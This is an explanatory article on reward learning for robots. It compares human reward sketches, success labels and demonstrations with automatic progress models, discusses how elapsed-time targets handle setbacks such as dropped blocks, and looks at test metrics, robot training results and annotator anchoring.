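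On the same assumptions, sparse labels become cheaper per useful clip than sketches once more than about 9 per cent of the clips show an apple being eaten. This suggests sketching early in a project, when the agent rarely succeeds, and switching to success labels or marks once it succeeds regularly. The 9 per cent threshold is only a rough guide, because a useful sketch and a useful label may not improve the reward model by the same amount.

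For demonstrations, the cost depends on how hard it is to get another successful recording. Suppose a successful recording takes d seconds to obtain and per-frame labels take l seconds more. For putting an object in a box, Konyushkova and colleagues used 28 demonstrations with per-frame labels or 181 with success labels. The per-frame labels save time if

28 × (d + l) < 181 × d

which means that l has to be less than about 5.5 times d. For the other three tasks, the limit is between 7 and 11 times d. These numbers of demonstrations came from the way the researchers sampled their data, not from a search for the smallest number that works, so the limits are approximate.

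If a person has to steer the robot through each demonstration and reset the blocks, d might be a minute. Labelling could take up to five and a half minutes per demonstration and still save time, which is more than enough for a sketch. If the store holds plenty of successful recordings and someone only has to confirm each success, d might be 5 seconds. The limit would then be 27 seconds, which is too short for a careful sketch but long enough to mark the frame where the success begins.

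## Can a model draw the curve instead of a person?

A reward model trained on sketches works for only one task. Progress models are more general. They take a video and a written instruction, such as "put the green block on the red one", and score each frame from 0 to 1 for progress towards the goal, which is what Cabi and colleagues asked people to draw.

A progress model still needs example curves to learn from. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys where these come from. Human sources include reward sketches, scores and marks on key moments. The most common automatic source is elapsed time in successful recordings.

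### Elapsed time as progress

If a recording has T frames and ends in success, frame t gets the height

t / T

This is easy to calculate, but it assumes that the robot progresses at a constant speed without setbacks and that the recording stops at the moment of success. In the stacking video, the stack is complete at frame 170 of 200, but that frame would get only 0.85. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Robometer* that some operators had kept recording after the task was done, so the researchers checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

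A dropped block causes a bigger problem. Suppose that in another 200-frame attempt, the arm drops the block at frame 100, starts moving back towards it at frame 140, holds it above the target again by frame 180 and completes the stack at frame 200.

| Frame | What it shows | Height a person might draw | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The gripper closes on the block | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 99 | The gripper holds the block above the target | 0.7 | 0.50 |
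| 140 | The block lies where it fell | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 180 | The gripper holds the block above the target again | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| 200 | The block is on the stack | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The drawn curve falls and rises again, while elapsed time gives a straight line. An agent rewarded for changes in that line's height would gain 0.005 in every frame, including the one in which it drops the block.

How often this matters depends on who controls the robot. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) marked mistakes frame by frame in recordings that all ended in success. In a task with medicine bottles, 7 per cent of recordings contained a mistake when an expert controlled the robot, compared with 73 per cent when a policy controlled it and a person stepped in to correct it. Elapsed time is therefore a fair approximation of progress in expert demonstrations but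 a poor one in an agent's own attempts, which a reward model has to judge.

### Playing the video backwards

A model trained only on smooth successes never sees progress fall. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create falls by rewinding. They play a successful video forwards to frame i, then backwards. After j frames of rewinding, the height is

(i − j) / T

When a clean 200-frame demonstration plays to frame 100 and then rewinds 60 frames, the curve rises to 0.50 and then falls to 0.20. On screen, the gripper seems to carry the block back and let go of it.

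A block that is really dropped reaches the table within a few frames and may land on its side, while a block in a rewound clip returns gently to where it started. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that physically impossible sequences do no harm because the robot will never produce them, but that does not help the model recognise a real drop. The rewound clip also ends before any recovery, so the model never learns from a fall followed by a rise.

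ReWiND needs only five demonstrations per task to adapt to a new workplace, but that figure excludes the data behind its general knowledge. Its main simulated tests used 100 demonstrations across 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 17 tasks it had not trained on. They measured how well its output correlated with time in successful recordings, and how well it ranked failures, near-misses and successes.

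| Version | Rank correlation with time | Rank correlation with the true order of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With the position of every frame as an input | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The full model receives position information only for the first frame, so that it can't infer progress from the frame numbers. Giving it position information for every frame improved the match with time (middle column) but made it worse at telling failure from success, so choosing a model by the match with time alone would have led to the wrong choice.

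### Using failures that have no curve

Failed attempts are plentiful, but their progress can go up and down, so labelling them frame by frame is expensive. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoid this by training Robometer on comparisons between recordings as well as on elapsed time. For example, the model learns that a recording of an expert completing a task is better than one of a failed attempt at the same task. Robometer's training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

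A comparison does not show where the failed attempt went wrong. The model has to learn this from the successful recordings and from rewound clips, which Robometer also uses. To stop it from judging by length, the researchers reduce both recordings to eight frames each. They also pair videos with the wrong instruction and train the model to predict zero progress throughout.

Robometer's rewards had a 14 per cent higher rank correlation on average than those of earlier models, and it was 32 per cent better than them at distinguishing successful from poor attempts. But it still gave high scores to some failures, such as the wrong-drawer attempts in Luo and colleagues' study.

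*RoboReward* creates failures by changing the instruction while keeping the video. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has succeeded at that task, made partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and failed at "clean the pot on the stove". *RoboReward* also creates examples by cutting successful videos short. In tests, the smaller of two models had an average error of 0.85 on a scale from 1 to 5 with both kinds of example, 1.08 without the shortened videos and 1.45 without any of the artificial failures.

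These models score whole episodes, so they do not produce a curve. Running one on longer and longer parts of a video would give a stepped line with only five possible values. This may not be a serious limitation. In a simulation with one reward per episode, agents learned about equally fast whether the reward model predicted five levels of progress or a continuous value, and more slowly when it predicted only success or failure.

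### Building curves from people's marks

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) presents REDS, which relies on marked boundaries between subtasks, as Grana does. Its target rises by one step each time a subtask is complete. Code marks the boundaries in simulation, but human annotators marked them for a real furniture-assembly task.

REDS does not have to match the height of the steps. Training reduces a distance based on the correlation ρ between the steps and the predicted rewards:

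distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation and about 0.71 for none. A separate loss makes later frames of a demonstration score higher than earlier ones, so the reward also rises within a subtask. Like elapsed time, this loss assumes that later frames show more progress, though on a smaller scale.

REDS automatically labels an agent's failed attempts so that it can learn from them. If the video stops resembling the current subtask closely enough, the software counts that subtask as failed and assigns all remaining frames to it. An arm that dropped a block and then finished the stack could therefore get no credit for the recovery.

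Wang and colleagues build setbacks into the curve. Their annotators mark the stages of a task and any mistakes. If a mistake lasts L frames and begins at height v, after progress has been rising by α per frame, the target falls on each frame of the mistake by

β = min(α, v / L)

and then climbs in a straight line to the end of the stage. Suppose the dropped-block example has only one stage, and an annotator marks frames 100 to 140 as a mistake. Progress has been rising by 0.005 per frame and has reached 0.50. Since 0.50 / 40 = 0.0125 is larger than 0.005, the target falls by 0.005 per frame to 0.30. It then rises to 0.77 at frame 180 and 1 at frame 200.

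The target now moves in the right direction, but the formula sets the size of the drop. At frame 110, the block has been on the table for a second and the target is still 0.45, above the 0.30 for the first grip at frame 60. In Grana, Cao and colleagues instead reset progress on the current part to zero as soon as an object is dropped. A person drawing the curve could decide how far it should fall after each accident.

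Even so, marks seem to be better training data than elapsed time. Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer on two long assembly tasks, once with its original targets and once with targets built from people's marks. Scores on two measures of how consistently the model tracked progress rose from 49–76 to 70–87.

### Asking a general-purpose model

Some methods need no progress data. *TOPReward* (2026) uses a general vision-language model, which takes both images and text. It shows the model the video up to a given frame and takes the probability the model gives to the instruction having been completed as its measure of progress. This avoids asking for a percentage, which many models are bad at producing.

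*SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt that has Google's Gemini models estimate progress as a percentage. The prompt supplies the previous and current images and the previous estimate, and warns that progress can fall and that the earlier estimate may be wrong. Without this warning, a model could carry one mistake through the rest of the episode by relying on its last estimate. In games, *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to produce a reward label for each frame.

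The closest automatic equivalent to sketching is *ARS* (2026), in which an AI agent first builds a timeline of events and has them independently verified. It then draws the curve by interpolating between points or editing single frames. Software reports the curve's shape and flags sudden jumps, and the agent checks these against the video and revises the curve if needed. In the stacking example, the agent should keep the jump at frame 100 because the block did fall.

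### What do the tests measure?

None of these models' tests uses curves that people drew freehand. The closest references are curves that software built from people's marks.

| Model | Compared with | Source of the reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Order of frames in successful recordings | Time | Rank correlation of 0.79 |
| REDS | Hand-written rewards in four simulated tasks | Simulator | Distance of 0.47 to 0.54 |
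| REDS | Subtask boundaries in furniture assembly | People's marks | Distance of 0.07 |
| RoboReward, larger model | Scores from 1 to 5 for whole episodes | Labels checked by people | Average error of 0.67 |
| Grana | Progress curves for 50 new tasks | People's marks | 21 per cent less error than the next best model |
| REMORA, from Wang and colleagues | Progress curves for two tasks | People's marks | Average error of 0.01 for parcels and 0.03 for bottles |

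The REDS distance of 0.07 means a correlation of about 0.99, while the distances of 0.47 to 0.54 mean correlations of only about 0.4 to 0.6. REDS learned to reproduce people's boundaries very closely, but that doesn't show that it could reproduce a graded curve between them.

Checking whether a model's estimates rise with frame order remains a popular test. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses it on eight datasets and also tests whether the model can classify 60 attempts as successes or failures. But a model loses points on the frame-order test when it correctly lowers its estimate after a drop, so Wang and colleagues compare the order of the predictions with the order of their targets instead. On the bottle recordings, REMORA's heights were slightly more accurate than those of SARM, an earlier model, but SARM ranked the frames better.

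The choice of test recordings matters as much as the choice of measure. Only one of the 196 parcel recordings contained a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle recordings, so the low error for parcels is almost no evidence that REMORA can track setbacks. Setbacks are hard to track in the bottle recordings because a held block could belong to the first attempt or the second, and averaging the two possibilities gives a height that fits neither. REMORA instead chooses the possibility closest to its previous estimate. Without this step, its error on the bottle task rose from 0.033 to 0.060.

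Simulator rewards do not always match human judgement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares people's ratings of task completion with simulators' own scores. On one set of 214 clips, the rank correlation was 0.83. But when a robot arm assisted a person, raters gave higher scores than the simulator because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool had touched its target. The simulator's scores are more reliable for hidden contact of this kind. With humanoid robots, the simulator gave higher scores than the raters because it rewarded upright, forward movement that people did not accept as walking. Human ratings are the better measure of whether a movement counts as a walk.

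### Do robots learn from the predictions?

*RoboReward* provides the best comparison with human feedback. It trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from either a person or one of two models. The person gave 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while the models gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
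|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Person | 75 per cent | 90 per cent |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 per cent | 45 per cent |

The agents trained on the person's rewards did best in both tasks, even though those rewards were only success labels. With 20 trials, the lead over RoboReward could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a model can replace much of a person's success labelling, but it did not test whether a model can replace sketching, because neither model gave feedback on individual frames.

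ReWiND provides a reward for every frame. Across five tasks on a two-armed robot, an hour of practice with these rewards raised the average success rate from 12 to 68 per cent. With an earlier progress model, the success rate rose only from 8 to 10 per cent. However, the robot also received a bonus when it succeeded, and in these experiments a person judged whether it had. That person was already needed to reset the objects.

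In the furniture task, REDS raised the average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45 after 150 practice episodes. Two other methods raised it by at most 0.15. REDS had learned from 300 demonstrations that people had marked, so it needed a lot of human annotation before it could train without an annotator.

### What automation saves, and what it misses

Scale is the strongest argument for replacing annotators. At one minute per sketch, a million recordings would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A trained progress model can score new recordings without annotation. It can also apply the same standard to the last recording as to the first, whereas annotators may get tired or raise their expectations as they work.

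That standard may still change from one task to the next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues could not use a fixed threshold to detect success because ReWiND's rewards covered different ranges in different unseen tasks. Accuracy also varies. The larger RoboReward model's average error was 0.67 overall but 1.39 on recordings of one two-armed robot. A team would have to calibrate the model for each task, much as it would calibrate a new annotator.

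New tasks often need some human annotation. ReWiND gave poor rewards to a successful demonstration in which two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate. Its developers blame a lack of two-armed recordings in Open X-Embodiment, a hidden sponge and bad camera angles. REDS had trouble with small changes, such as a table leg turning as the robot screwed it in. But adapting a model can take much less work than training one. Cao and colleagues adapted Grana to each of five long tasks with 15 annotated recordings. At 1.5 minutes of annotation per minute of video, annotating 15 recordings of three to five minutes would take between one and two hours per task.

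Hazards need separate attention because a robot can make progress while doing damage. If an arm knocks over a glass on its way to the block, it is still closer to completing the stack, so a progress model may raise its estimate, whereas the drawing rules for the apple game would require −10. Preferences about how the robot should work also need separate attention, because a curve based on elapsed time gives a rough grip and a gentle one the same height if they happen at the same point in the recording. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that people can judge whether a grip is stable or contact is acceptable, which is hard to infer from time alone.

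### Correcting a predicted curve

People and models can also share the work. The interface that Zhai and colleagues describe can use the robot's movements to propose frames where progress may have changed. Annotators then add, remove or move these points and give each a signed value, which is negative if, for example, the robot drops an object. To judge generated robot videos, *RoboJudge* (2026) averages scores from three AI models, and people then correct the result and write a short note on the visual evidence.

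A sketching tool could work the same way, with a predicted curve already in the strip when the annotator opens the video. If the curve is right except for a missing drop, the annotator would only have to redraw a few seconds. But people may stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for a block lying on the table. An annotator working alone would draw 0.2, but after seeing the prediction, they lower the curve only to 0.4. The model then trains on a value that is still too high. If the team also uses the corrected curves for testing, the model's error appears to be 0.2 when it is really 0.4.

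RoboReward's test set may have a mild form of this problem. Software generated many of the labels, and people checked that each was justified rather than scoring the videos blind. If they accepted some wrong labels, a model trained on labels from the same software could score well by repeating the software's mistakes. One part of the test set avoids this because people scored it after watching real attempts. On that part, training reduced the larger model's error by 9 per cent, from 0.85 to 0.77, compared with 25 per cent on the whole test set. The human-scored part also contains different robots and failures, which could help explain the difference.

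A team can measure how much annotators defer to the model by hiding its prediction for one video in ten until the annotator has drawn a curve, then showing the prediction and letting the annotator revise the curve. If the revised curve is usually closer to the prediction, either the model is catching people's mistakes or people are deferring to it. To find out which, the team can erase a real drop from some of the predicted curves and count how many annotators put it back. The team should test the model only against curves that people drew without seeing a prediction.
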